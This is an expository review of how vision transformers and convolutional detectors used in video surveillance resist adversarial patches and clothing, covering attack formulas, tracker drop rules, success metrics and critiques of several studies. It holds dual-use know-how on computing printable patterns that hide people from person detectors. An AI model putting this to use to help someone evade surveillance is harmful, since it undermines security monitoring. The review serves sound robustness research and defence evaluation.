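# Vision transformers in video surveillance and how well they resist adversarial patches, clothing and light

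## Vision transformers, adversarial patches and how evasion is measured

Automated video surveillance uses neural networks to find people and objects in camera footage, follow them from frame to frame and alert an operator. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection of one billion surveillance cameras worldwide in 2021. Until about 2020, nearly all of these networks were convolutional networks, which process a picture by combining the outputs of small local filters. The newer vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into fixed squares and relates them to each other through an operation called attention. Some of the most accurate detectors now use ViTs.

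An attacker can fool both designs by computing a pattern that makes the network err, printing it and carrying it past the camera. A pattern confined to one region is called an adversarial patch, while a garment covered in such a pattern is called adversarial clothing. Most attacks that matter for surveillance are hiding attacks, which aim to make a detector miss an object.

### How a vision transformer works

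The transformer was first designed for machine translation. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing it as little as they could. Their model cuts a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 squares, each 16 by 16 pixels. (In general, a picture of H by W pixels and squares of side P give N = HW/P² squares.) Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token. The model adds a second learned vector to each token to encode its position, because attention on its own ignores order. It also puts an extra "class token" at the front of the sequence. After the last layer, a small classifier turns that class token into a label for the picture.

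In between come the attention layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value vector. Q, K and V hold these vectors, one row per token, and dₖ is the number of entries in each query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which gives a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with dₖ, which would stall training. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all tokens.

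The formula puts no cap on a single token's influence on that average. If one token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the last score from 0 to 6 increases its weight to 98%, so the output consists almost entirely of that token's value. A real model softens this somewhat by running several attention operations, or heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 heads in each of 12 layers.

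A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, and each layer combines only neighbouring values. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each layer widens the view by two pixels, so a view 224 pixels wide would take 112 layers. Designers reduce that number by shrinking the picture between layers. In a ViT, any two squares of the picture can affect each other within one layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) measured how far attention reaches in trained models. In the lowest layers, some attention heads attended to nearby squares and others to the whole picture, while in the higher layers all of them attended to the whole picture. In principle, a small adversarial patch in one corner can therefore affect distant squares from the first layer.

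The drawback of this freedom is that a ViT has to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together, an assumption built into convolutional networks. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on a mid-sized collection of 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, the models scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. They matched or beat those networks after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

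### Classifiers, detectors and backbones

Models called transformers differ considerably in how an attacker might target them. A ViT classifier gives one label for the whole image. Surveillance mostly needs a detector, which gives a box, a class and a confidence score for each object. Detectors have a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns features into boxes. Either part can be a transformer while the other is not.

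*Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduces ViTDet, which adds a conventional detection head to an ordinary ViT. Its input images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or 4,096 tokens, and comparing every token with every other in every layer would take too much computation. Most layers therefore compare tokens only within windows of 14 by 14 tokens, and by default four layers pass information across the whole image. Because most layers are limited in this way, a finding about a ViT classifier may not apply to this sort of detector.

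*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, in which a convolutional backbone shrinks the picture 32-fold in each direction and a transformer processes the resulting features. The transformer also takes a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, and turns each into either a class with a box or "no object". A hiding attack succeeds when no query produces a detection of the person. A patch that defeats DETR may exploit the convolutional backbone, the attention layers or both, so one can infer little about ViTs from its success.

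The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) sorts detectors along the same lines and adds a class built entirely from transformers. More recent models combine the parts freely. RF-DETR (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) joins a pretrained ViT backbone to a DETR-style decoder. Its makers report that it was the first real-time detector to exceed 60 points of average precision on COCO, the standard collection of labelled everyday photographs.

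| Type of model | Backbone | What produces the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT classifier | ViT | A label from the class token | The original ViT |
| Detector with a ViT backbone | ViT | A conventional detection head | ViTDet |
| Transformer detector on a convolutional backbone | Convolutional | Attention and object queries | DETR |
| Transformer detector with a ViT backbone | ViT | Attention and object queries | RF-DETR |
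| Convolutional detector | Convolutional | A convolutional head | YOLO26 |

The last row is probably still the most common in practice. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call the convolutional YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for the company that makes it and have an interest in saying so, but they give a plausible reason. Standard convolutions run on almost any chip, while transformer detectors often need special operations or large pretrained backbones. They also acknowledge that transformer detectors have narrowed the accuracy gap. Tests on convolutional detectors, which supply much of the evidence from real garments and real cameras, therefore remain relevant to surveillance systems now in use. They are weaker evidence about the ViT-based systems that may replace those systems.

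### From camera to alert

The detector is the first stage of a longer chain and draws boxes in each frame. A tracker then links boxes across frames into a track, and re-identification compares appearances, so that a person who walks behind a pillar or into the view of another camera keeps the same identity. Finally, a rule acts on the result, for instance by raising an alert when somebody enters a closed yard. Each stage depends on the previous one, so without a box there is no image of the person to compare, no track to extend and nothing for the rule to act on. Missed detections can therefore suppress an alarm, as Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) note in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*.

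How many missed detections it takes to lose a track depends on the tracker. Deep SORT, a widely known tracker introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017), predicts where each tracked box should appear next and compares new boxes with up to 100 stored appearances from each track. Adding the appearance comparison cut identity switches on a public benchmark from 1,423 to 781. Deep SORT drops a new track unless a detection matches it in each of its first three frames. It drops an established track after a set number of frames without a match, which was 30 in the paper's tests.

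These rules help a tracker avoid losing people it is already following. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed the same effect for objects tracked by self-driving cars. In a common configuration at 30 frames per second, an attack had to prevent an object from being detected for 60 consecutive frames before the tracker dropped it. If an attack works on 98% of frames and fails at random, it will succeed 60 times in a row only about 30% of the time.

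Somebody who wears the pattern on entering the scene has an easier task, since they only need to keep a track from starting. Even so, a high miss rate may not be enough. Suppose the detector misses the wearer in 60% of frames, again at random. It will then detect them in three consecutive frames after about 24 frames on average, which is less than a second of video. Real misses cluster, because the angle, distance and light hardly change from one frame to the next, so the true delay could be much longer. Nobody can therefore convert a miss rate per frame into a chance of crossing a camera's view unnoticed, which is why Dela Cruz and colleagues want tests that follow an attack over time.

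Short gaps in detection cause a different problem. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of tracking systems, illustrates how an object that goes undetected for a single frame can be assigned a new identity when it reappears. A rule that measures how long someone has been standing at a door would then start timing again from zero.

### Attacks as optimisation problems

Training adjusts a model so that its error on given pictures falls. An attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts the picture so that the error rises. In its oldest form the adjustment is a faint change over the whole image, and Nguyen and colleagues write the condition for success as

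h(x + σ) ≠ y, with ‖σ‖ₚ < η

Here x is the picture, y the correct answer, h the trained model and σ the adversarial perturbation, which is the change made to the picture. The size of the change is ‖σ‖ₚ, and η is its limit. If size means the largest change to any one pixel, no pixel may change by more than η. In the best-known example, a change of this kind makes the classifier label a panda a "gibbon", while people still see a panda. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes in its definition that a human must give both pictures the same label.

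This attack is nearly useless to a person in front of a camera. The change σ has a value for every pixel of one particular frame, including the pavement and the sky, and a passer-by controls only what they wear or carry. The attacker would have to alter the digital picture between the camera and the model. *DPatch* (2018) raises this objection about web cameras and autonomous vehicles. Anyone with such access to a video stream could also simply delete the person from it. Faint changes also tend to fade when printed and photographed, though not always. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a classifier misread a large share of printed adversarial images through a phone camera.

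An adversarial patch need not be faint, but it is confined to one region of the image. Brown and colleagues introduced the method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), with printed patterns that could be placed anywhere in a scene and made a classifier report a chosen object regardless of what else was in view. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) writes the altered picture as Mδ + (1 − M)x, where δ is the patch, x is the original picture, and M is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The pixels inside the patch can therefore change without limit, while the rest of the picture stays the same.

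To find the pattern, the attacker solves a problem that Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, state in this general form:

δ* = argmin over δ of E[ L( f( A(x, δ, t) ), y ) ] + λ·TV(δ)

The operation A places the patch δ in the picture x after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The detector is f, and y is the correct label. For a hiding attack, the loss L is typically the confidence with which the detector reports the person, so a low value is good for the attacker. E is the average over many pictures and transformations. The last term, total variation, penalises jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Because the average runs over many pictures, the resulting patch does not depend on any one frame, and the attacker can print it in advance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list a 2019 patch against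 person detectors, along with attacks that use clothing, stickers and light.

Averaging over transformations is called expectation over transformation, and Athalye and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their best-known example was a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most angles. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it.

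Two imaginary patterns show the effect of averaging. One lowers the detector's confidence to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.90 from the side, an average of about 0.48. The other lowers it to 0.30 from both directions. A search that tested only frontal views would select the first pattern, while one that averaged both views would select the second. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the second hides its wearer in both views. Other angles, sizes and brightness levels are averaged in the same way.

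But the average covers only the conditions the attacker has simulated. Nguyen and colleagues list real-world obstacles to an attack: printers lose fine detail, bodies bend, and cameras differ in resolution and lens. A digital test, in which researchers paste a pattern into stored photographs, is therefore weaker evidence of how an attack would work on a street than a test with a printed garment in front of a camera.

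### What the attacker knows

Finding δ is easiest when the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the detector's output, which requires access to the model's internals. *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses the usual terms, white-box for an attack with this access and black-box for one without it. A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly and learn from its outputs, or compute the pattern on a different model and try it on the target. If the pattern also works on the target, the attack is said to transfer.

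The operator of a surveillance camera partly determines which case applies. Jocher and colleagues publish their code and trained models, and Robinson and colleagues also publish code. An operator who installs a public detector unchanged should assume that attackers can get an exact copy. If the operator retrains it on private footage, attackers have to transfer their attack from a different model, which may be harder. A failed transfer attack in testing gives little assurance, though, because the next attacker may start from a model that resembles the target more closely. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues tested defences against white-box attacks, as the worst case.

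An adaptive attack is one that the attacker computes with full knowledge of the defence. If a defence detects patches by their harsh texture, an adaptive attacker searches for a smooth pattern that still hides the wearer. Tests against older attacks do not cover that case, and most defences are empirical, meaning that they are supported only by such tests. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no attack within stated limits can change the result.

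### Measuring evasion

The simplest measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test images in which the model misses or misclassifies the target. Papers differ in what they count as a success. Shao defines ASR as Q/P, where P is the number of images the model classifies correctly without a patch and Q is the number of those it assigns to the attacker's chosen class once the patch is added. Any other wrong answer counts as a failed attack, which is too strict a standard for someone who only wants to go unnoticed.

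Evaluating a detector also requires a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. If a person's true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, a reported box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 square pixels out of 6,000, an IoU of 0.67. At 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.43. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the second box counts as a false alarm and the person as missed, although a guard watching the screen would still see a box on the person.

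A detector attaches a confidence score to each box. Lowering the threshold for reporting boxes finds more people but also produces more false alarms. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people found. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over the whole range of recall, so higher is better. On COCO, AP is also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as *RT-DETRv4* (2025) explains. Zheng and colleagues use only the 0.5 threshold, which is more lenient, so a score of 60 in their patch experiments is not directly comparable to a score of 60 on COCO.

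AP can also stay the same when an attack causes a system to miss people. If an attack lowers the confidence for every person from 0.9 to 0.45 while false boxes stay at 0.1, the people still rank above the false boxes, so AP does not change. But a system with its alarm threshold at 0.5 would miss everyone. ASR at the system's actual threshold captures this failure but ignores false alarms, so it is best to have both measures.

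Neither number means much without a control. Suppose a detector misses 60 of 100 people in patterned shirts. Detectors also miss people in ordinary clothes who are far away, in shadow or half hidden by a railing. So the experimenters photograph the same people in the same places in plain shirts, and the detector misses 10. The patterned shirts have added 50 percentage points, give or take ten points or slightly more due to chance with a sample of 100. If we follow Shao and count only the 90 people the detector found in plain shirts, it misses 50 to 60 of them in patterned shirts, depending on how many people it missed in both, so the ASR is between 56% and 67%.

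Some or all of the 50-point difference may come from wearing a bold print of any kind, which could break up the outline of a body, rather than from the computed pattern. Testing this requires another control, a shirt with an equally bold random or ordinary print. If the detector misses 35 people in that shirt, the optimisation accounts for 25 of the 50 points and the bold print for the other 25. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) makes this comparison for classifiers, reporting accuracy under both random and adversarial patches.

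The choice of the hundred cases also matters. A hundred frames from one walk past one camera show only one person, one shirt and one afternoon's light, so a gap of 50 points between two such walks could come from a change in the light, such as a passing cloud.

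## Patches against vision transformer image classifiers

Within about a year of the ViT's introduction, several groups reported that it withstood adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks did. They were testing faint changes to the whole image, not patches. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, review these studies and repeat the comparison. They set DeiT-S, a small ViT, against ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size. When the attack could change each pixel by at most a thousandth of the brightness range, the robust accuracy of DeiT-S was 18.70 percentage points higher. (Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack.)

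The usual explanation was that convolutional networks rely on local detail, which faint noise can corrupt, while attention lets a ViT use information from the whole image. Fu and colleagues found some support for this. ViTs that restrict attention to small windows or include convolutional layers were easier to fool than plain ViTs, but harder to fool than convolutional networks.

### How much of the difference came from training

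*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) argues that early claims of this kind often rested on unfair comparisons between large, extensively pre-trained ViTs and smaller convolutional networks. It also describes a subtle distortion of the image's frequency components that hurts ViTs more than ResNets, so the resistance of ViTs even to faint changes depends on the type of change.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, recount how Bai and colleagues gave ViTs and convolutional networks more similar training in 2021. Both went through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Bai and colleagues also replaced the convolutional network's activation function, and the ViT's advantage disappeared. Croce and Hein tested the resulting models with changes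 of up to 4/255 per pixel, or four steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Robust accuracy was 36.7% for ResNet-50, the convolutional network, and 35.6% for DeiT-S, the ViT.

DeiT-S did keep an advantage against attacks it had not met in training. When Croce and Hein limited the total size of the change (its Euclidean length) instead of the change per pixel, DeiT-S scored 40.1% and ResNet-50 scored 15.6%. But attention may not be the main reason. In separate, shorter training runs, they gave a ResNet-50 a new first layer that cuts the picture into non-overlapping squares, as a ViT does. Its score against this kind of attack rose from 16.7% to 35.4%, although it has no attention layers.

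The standard reference for such comparisons is a public ranking of adversarially trained classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, test every model with the same set of attacks. These are some of their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel:

| Model | Type | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
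| Swin-L | ViT with windowed attention | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | Convolutional | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | ViT | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | Convolutional | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Swin is a ViT that computes attention inside small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose designers borrowed features from Swin. The fairest comparison in the table is between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, because Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained both with the same recipe and began both with a "stem" of convolutional layers. ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 1.5 points, while Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 1.2. RobustBench uses 5,000 ImageNet pictures, so chance can move a score by about a point either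 way, and neither family has a clear lead. Singh and colleagues also found that their ConvNeXts did better against the type of attack used in training, while their ViTs did better against other types. Croce and Hein had found much the same for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

Training data can affect scores by far more than a point or two. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large ViT that beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points after training on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images. The RobustBench table does not include this model, and without a convolutional network trained on the same data, the result is weak evidence about architecture. The same is true of the ranking for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, where a convolutional network leads with 73.71% and the best transformer ranks 44th with 57.58%. According to RobustBench, the leader trained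 on 300 million extra synthetic images, while no such supplement is listed for the transformer. The newest entries in both rankings date from 2024, so stronger models may exist.

Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unattacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same architecture, and the adversarially trained models were on average 8.52 points less accurate on these images. An operator would have to accept this loss every day, even if no attack ever came. RobustBench also measures only protection against changes that are too small to survive well when printed and filmed.

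### Changing one square out of 196

An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount but only in one place, the reverse of the conditions in those tests. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compares ViTs with convolutional networks when an attacker changes the 16-by-16-pixel square covered by a single token, about 0.5% of the image.

A preliminary test supported the objection about unequal training. Changing only the normalisation techniques in a small ResNet raised the attack's success from 51.3% to 71.1%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore trained two pairs of models from scratch on the same data with identical settings: DeiT-small with ResNet50, and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18. The models in each pair were similar in size and accuracy.

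The attack was white-box and worked on one picture at a time. It filled a square with noise and adjusted the noise step by step to lower the probability of the correct label. Gu and colleagues counted only pictures that both models had labelled correctly beforehand, and report the share that each model then got wrong, which they call the fooling rate:

| Squares changed | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
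|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

Each rate is an average over about 19,600 pictures, so chance cannot explain the differences. The attack also made the ViTs predict a label of the attacker's choice more often (24.9% for DeiT-small against 7.4% for ResNet50), and it needed fewer steps to succeed on them.

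DeiT-small withstood natural corruptions better than ResNet50. When Gu and colleagues applied corruptions such as noise or blur to 96 of the 196 squares in each picture, DeiT-small mislabelled 7.4% of the pictures and ResNet50 18.2%. With all 196 squares corrupted, the rates were 38.9% and 49.8%. In RobustBench's ranking for natural corruptions on ImageNet, a DeiT of the same size also did better, with 62.91% accuracy against 53.28% for the best ResNet-50, although their training differed. A ViT that copes well with rain on the lens may still be easier than a ResNet to fool with an adversarial patch.

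### The role of attention

Gu and colleagues trace both results to attention. A ViT can give a damaged square little weight and rely on the others, but the same mechanism lets a computed pattern attract extra weight. They checked this by calculating how strongly each pixel influences the output. The most influential pixel in the image lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small, compared with 0.17% for ResNet50. The patch accounted for 1.98% of the total influence in DeiT-small, about four times its share of the area, and 0.42% in ResNet50, slightly less than its share.

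These figures suggest that the patch diverts DeiT only partly. In more than nine cases out of ten, the most influential pixel was still outside the patch, and the attention maps show the model looking mainly at the object. This fits poorly with the paper's formal argument, which assumes that the patch receives nearly all of the attention weight. However, influence on the output is not the same as attention weight, and a modest shift in attention in each of twelve layers could add up.

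Comparisons with other architectures are more persuasive. MLP-Mixer cuts the picture into the same squares but has no attention, and changing one square fooled it in 31.36% of cases, about the same as ResNet50. If the squares themselves were the weakness, MLP-Mixer should have done as badly as DeiT. Swin, which uses windowed attention, was as robust as the convolutional networks, and LeViT, which combines convolution and attention, was in between.

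Gu and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness by dividing all attention scores by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zᵢⱼ/T)

Here Zᵢⱼ is the score that token i gives to token j, and αᵢⱼ is the resulting weight. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 6, the last token received 98% of the weight. If that token belongs to the patch, T = 2 cuts its share to 82% and T = 4 to 60%. This smoothing made DeiT more robust and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean pictures, while Swin hardly benefited. But an attacker who knows T can try to compensate. In the example with T = 2, a score of 12 would raise the patch's weight to 99%.

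### A shift of one pixel

The attack depends on the patch lining up with the grid of squares, which is a serious weakness outside the laboratory. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished patch by a single pixel, it fooled DeiT-small in less than 0.3% of cases. The shifted pattern straddles the grid, so no token contains all of it.

Moving the patch by 16 pixels places it exactly on the neighbouring token. Gu and colleagues describe it as still highly effective there, but the fooling rate fell from 61.5% to about 8% on DeiT-small and was about 29% on DeiT-tiny. Patches against ResNet50, which has no token grid, were also fragile and fooled the model in at most 0.5% of cases once shifted. The attack had tuned each patch to one picture and one position, and the patches hardly worked on other pictures either.

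An attacker can also choose a random position, which need not line up with the grid, and compute the pattern for that position. This lowered the fooling rate on DeiT-small only from 61.5% to 47.9%, and the ViT remained easier to fool than its convolutional counterpart. Misalignment alone therefore weakens the attack far less than moving a finished pattern, which removes nearly all of its effect. Somebody walking past a camera faces the harder problem of a moving pattern, because it lands on different pixels in every frame and the rest of the image changes too.

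### Patch-Fool and a stronger attack

Gu and colleagues used an attack that other researchers had designed with convolutional networks in mind, and attention turned out to be a weak point. Fu and colleagues built an attack, Patch-Fool, that goes for attention directly. It first picks the square that receives the most attention from the rest of the picture, and then looks for pixel values that maximise

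J = J_CE + α · Σ aₚ(l, h, i)

J_CE is the usual classification loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The sum runs over all layers, heads and tokens, and aₚ(l, h, i) is the attention weight from token i to the attacked token p in head h of layer l. The constant α balances the two goals. An ordinary attack maximises J_CE alone, so it draws attention to the attacked token only indirectly. Where the goals conflict, Patch-Fool drops the part of the attention goal that would make a wrong label less likely. Later attacks on transformer detectors also target attention.

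Under this attack on a single square, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy 16.31 points lower than ResNet-50. Under faint changes to the whole image, Fu and colleagues had found DeiT-S 18.70 points ahead. They conclude that which family is more robust depends on how many pixels within a square the attacker changes and by how much. However, Gu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny weaker than ResNet18 even when the change to one square was too faint to see (11.2% against 2.9%), so concentrating the change in one token may itself matter. The matched pairs used by Gu and colleagues are also better evidence about architecture, because Fu and colleagues used the published versions of both models, which were trained differently.

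Croce and Hein then showed that much of the difference came from the attack. Their attack tried every possible position of a 16-by-16-pixel patch, on and off the grid, and refined the most promising ones. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, robust accuracy was 0.0% for DeiT-S with ordinary training, 1.2% for ResNet-50, and 4.1% for XCiT-S, a transformer with convolutional layers. In a previously published test, a larger DeiT had kept an accuracy of 13.1% with the patch fixed in the top left corner. Croce and Hein reduced that to 0%.

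The choice of architecture makes almost no difference against an attacker who knows the model and can adjust the pattern to each picture. DeiT-S failed completely whether or not the patches were aligned with its grid. Adversarial training against faint changes helped somewhat, raising robust accuracy to 21.4% for DeiT-S and 14.5% for ResNet-50. Without an attack, those adversarially trained models labelled 66.4% and 68.2% of the pictures correctly, so a patch covering half a percent of the picture still lowered their accuracy by 45 and 53.7 points.

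### Patches that work in any position

None of these attackers had to print anything. In 2023, Shao set out to make a pattern that would work anywhere in any picture. In his method, a small generator network turns random noise into a pattern, and a program pastes the pattern into training pictures at random positions. The ViT under attack stays unchanged, and its output tells the generator how to improve. The goal is to raise

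log P(ŷ | T(p, x))

where ŷ is a label chosen by the attacker and T(p, x) is the picture x with the patch p at a random position. Because the position keeps changing, the search cannot settle on a pattern that works only when it lines up with the grid.

The attack succeeds much less often with smaller patches. Against ViT-B/16, a standard mid-sized ViT, a patch of 80 by 80 pixels, covering 13% of the picture, reached an ASR of 97.1%. The ASR fell to 69.6% with 64 by 64 pixels (8% of the picture) and to 6.7% with 48 by 48 pixels (5%). The larger ViT-L/16 was a little harder to fool at every patch size.

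The token grid helps to explain the steep rise. A square patch 80 pixels wide covers at least 16 complete tokens wherever it is placed, while one 48 pixels wide may cover only four. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small every time with four tokens, but they computed a new pattern for each image and accepted any wrong label. Shao used one pattern for all images, and his ASR counts only the chosen label as a success.

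Swin did worst in these tests, with an attack success rate of 59.5% for the smallest patch and 99.6% for the largest. Gu and colleagues, however, had found it as robust as convolutional networks. Shao thinks that Swin's reliance on fine local detail makes it vulnerable. Another possibility is that windowed attention limits the effect of a patch the size of one token but not of one that extends across several windows. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other, and it would be rash to choose Swin for its resistance to patches until somebody does.

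The patches still worked after some of the changes a printed object undergoes. Shifting the colours changed the ASR on ViT-B/16 by less than a percentage point, and the patch kept over 80% of its ASR when Shao halved its brightness range. He also printed patches on ordinary paper and photographed them beside objects with a phone, indoors and outdoors, sometimes bent or at an angle. The classifier mislabelled several of these photographs, but he does not report how many he took or how many failed, so the success rate of the printed patches is unknown. He tested no convolutional networks, so his results cannot show whether ViTs are easier to attack in this way.

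Shao's patch still requires access to the target model. The patterns for Swin and ViT-B/16 look very different, which he gives as the reason such patches transfer poorly between models. *In Transformer We Trust?* likewise reports that attacks do not transfer easily between convolutional networks and ViTs. In a test of ten ImageNet classifiers in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches fooled ViT-B/16 in 0.71% of cases and a small Swin in 0.67%, but the small convolutional network SqueezeNet in 58.00%. Adding natural noise to the picture raised the ViT's rate to as much as 5.70%. Given what Croce and Hein achieved with a single square, these low rates look more like those of patches made for other models than of patches computed on the ViT itself.

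### Creased cloth and the person classifier

The classifiers discussed so far sort pictures into ImageNet's many categories, such as dog breeds. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify whether a picture shows a person, a task closer to surveillance that they chose with border security and law enforcement in mind. They trained and tested the models on a balanced set of 25,000 people and objects, cropped from COCO photographs with a 15% margin around each.

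Cools and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of ViT-B/16 that differed in pre-training. Two Google models were pre-trained on labelled images, one, they report, on ImageNet-1k and the other on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The other two, DINO and DINOv3, were pre-trained without labels. In all four, they froze the first eight of the twelve layers and adapted only the last four and the final classifier, so most of each model's pre-trained weights stayed unchanged.

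The attack is an adaptation of DAP, a method for evading convolutional person detectors with patterned clothing. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_class + β·L_sim + γ·L_tv

L_class lowers the probability of "person", L_sim keeps the patch similar to a chosen natural image so it looks less suspicious, and L_tv is the total variation penalty. During the search, the program rotates, resizes and shears the patch, varies its brightness, and adds a smooth distortion that simulates a fold in a shirt. The pattern should then keep working when cloth bends.

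| Pre-training of the ViT-B/16 | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy in the attack test, no patch | Accuracy with patch | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, ImageNet-21k | 99.60% | 99.40% | 59.60% | 40.04% |
| DINOv3, no labels | 81.00% | 94.20% | 32.80% | 65.17% |
| Labelled, ImageNet-1k | 99.60% | 99.40% | 33.40% | 66.40% |
| DINO, no labels | 96.72% | 95.80% | 0.02% | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues define ASR as the share of pictures of people in which the model fails to report a person when the patch is present. By this measure, even the best of the four models missed the person in two out of five pictures, and DINO did so in nearly all of them. However, these numbers do not measure the effect of a printed shirt.

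One reason is the size of the patch. In the test, it covered between 30% and 60% of the picture, or 59 to 118 of the 196 tokens, whereas Shao needed 13%. Because each picture is a close crop, a patch of that size at a random position will often hide much of the person, so a blank sheet of card would presumably cause some misses too. Cools and colleagues did not test a random or ordinary pattern of equal size, and they list this comparison as future work. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 40% or the 66% comes from the computed pattern rather than from covering people up. The near-total failure of DINO is harder to explain by covering alone, but it needs the same control.

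Cools and colleagues ran all their tests digitally, so the crease simulation has not been checked against real creases. They list testing printed patches under different light and viewing angles as a next step. They also did not repeat the attack without simulated creases, so it is unknown how much the simulation contributes.

After fine-tuning, DINOv3 had an accuracy of 81.00% and found only 68.58% of the people, but in the attack test its accuracy without a patch was 94.20%. Cools and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is far too large for chance on a test set of this size. It makes the patch's effect uncertain because their ASR includes people whom the model would have missed anyway. The patch added about 34 points to DINOv3's miss rate if the model misses 31% of people without one, as it did after fine-tuning, but about 59 points if it misses only about 6%, as the attack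 test suggests. The other three models missed fewer than 1% of people after fine-tuning, so the problem hardly affects their results.

### What transferred, and whether pre-training data helped

Cools and colleagues conclude that adversarial patches transfer from convolutional networks to ViTs, and their introduction describes patches made on the convolutional detector YOLOv5 and then tried on ViTs. But their method section suggests that they computed a separate patch on each target, because the loss uses a classifier's predicted probability of "person" and the number of optimisation steps differs for each ViT. If so, the attack was white-box, and they transferred the method of making patches from convolutional networks rather than the patches themselves.

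A shirt made to defeat a common convolutional detector would also threaten a ViT its maker had never seen if the pattern itself transferred, but if only the method transfers, the attacker still needs the ViT or a close copy. The only direct sign that patterns transfer is one picture in which the patch made for the ImageNet-21k model lowers the other Google model's confidence in "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%. Both models are ViTs of the same design, so even many such pictures would not show that patterns transfer between architectures.

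Cools and colleagues also conclude that more pre-training data makes a ViT more resistant. Their evidence is the two Google models, which had an ASR of 40.04% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and 66.40% after ImageNet-1k. The 26-point difference is large, and the idea is plausible because varied pictures might teach a model to recognise people from many different cues. But they compared only one pair of models and, as far as the method section indicates, made one patch for each. The search for a patch starts from random values, so another attempt could produce a stronger or weaker one. They also optimised the patch for the ImageNet-1k model for about a third more steps, which may have made that attack stronger.

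The comparison also depends on the two models having been trained on different data. Developers often pre-train a ViT on ImageNet-21k and then train it further on ImageNet-1k. If Google's second model was trained this way, both models would have been trained on the larger collection, and the 26 points would have to come from the later training or from the attack.

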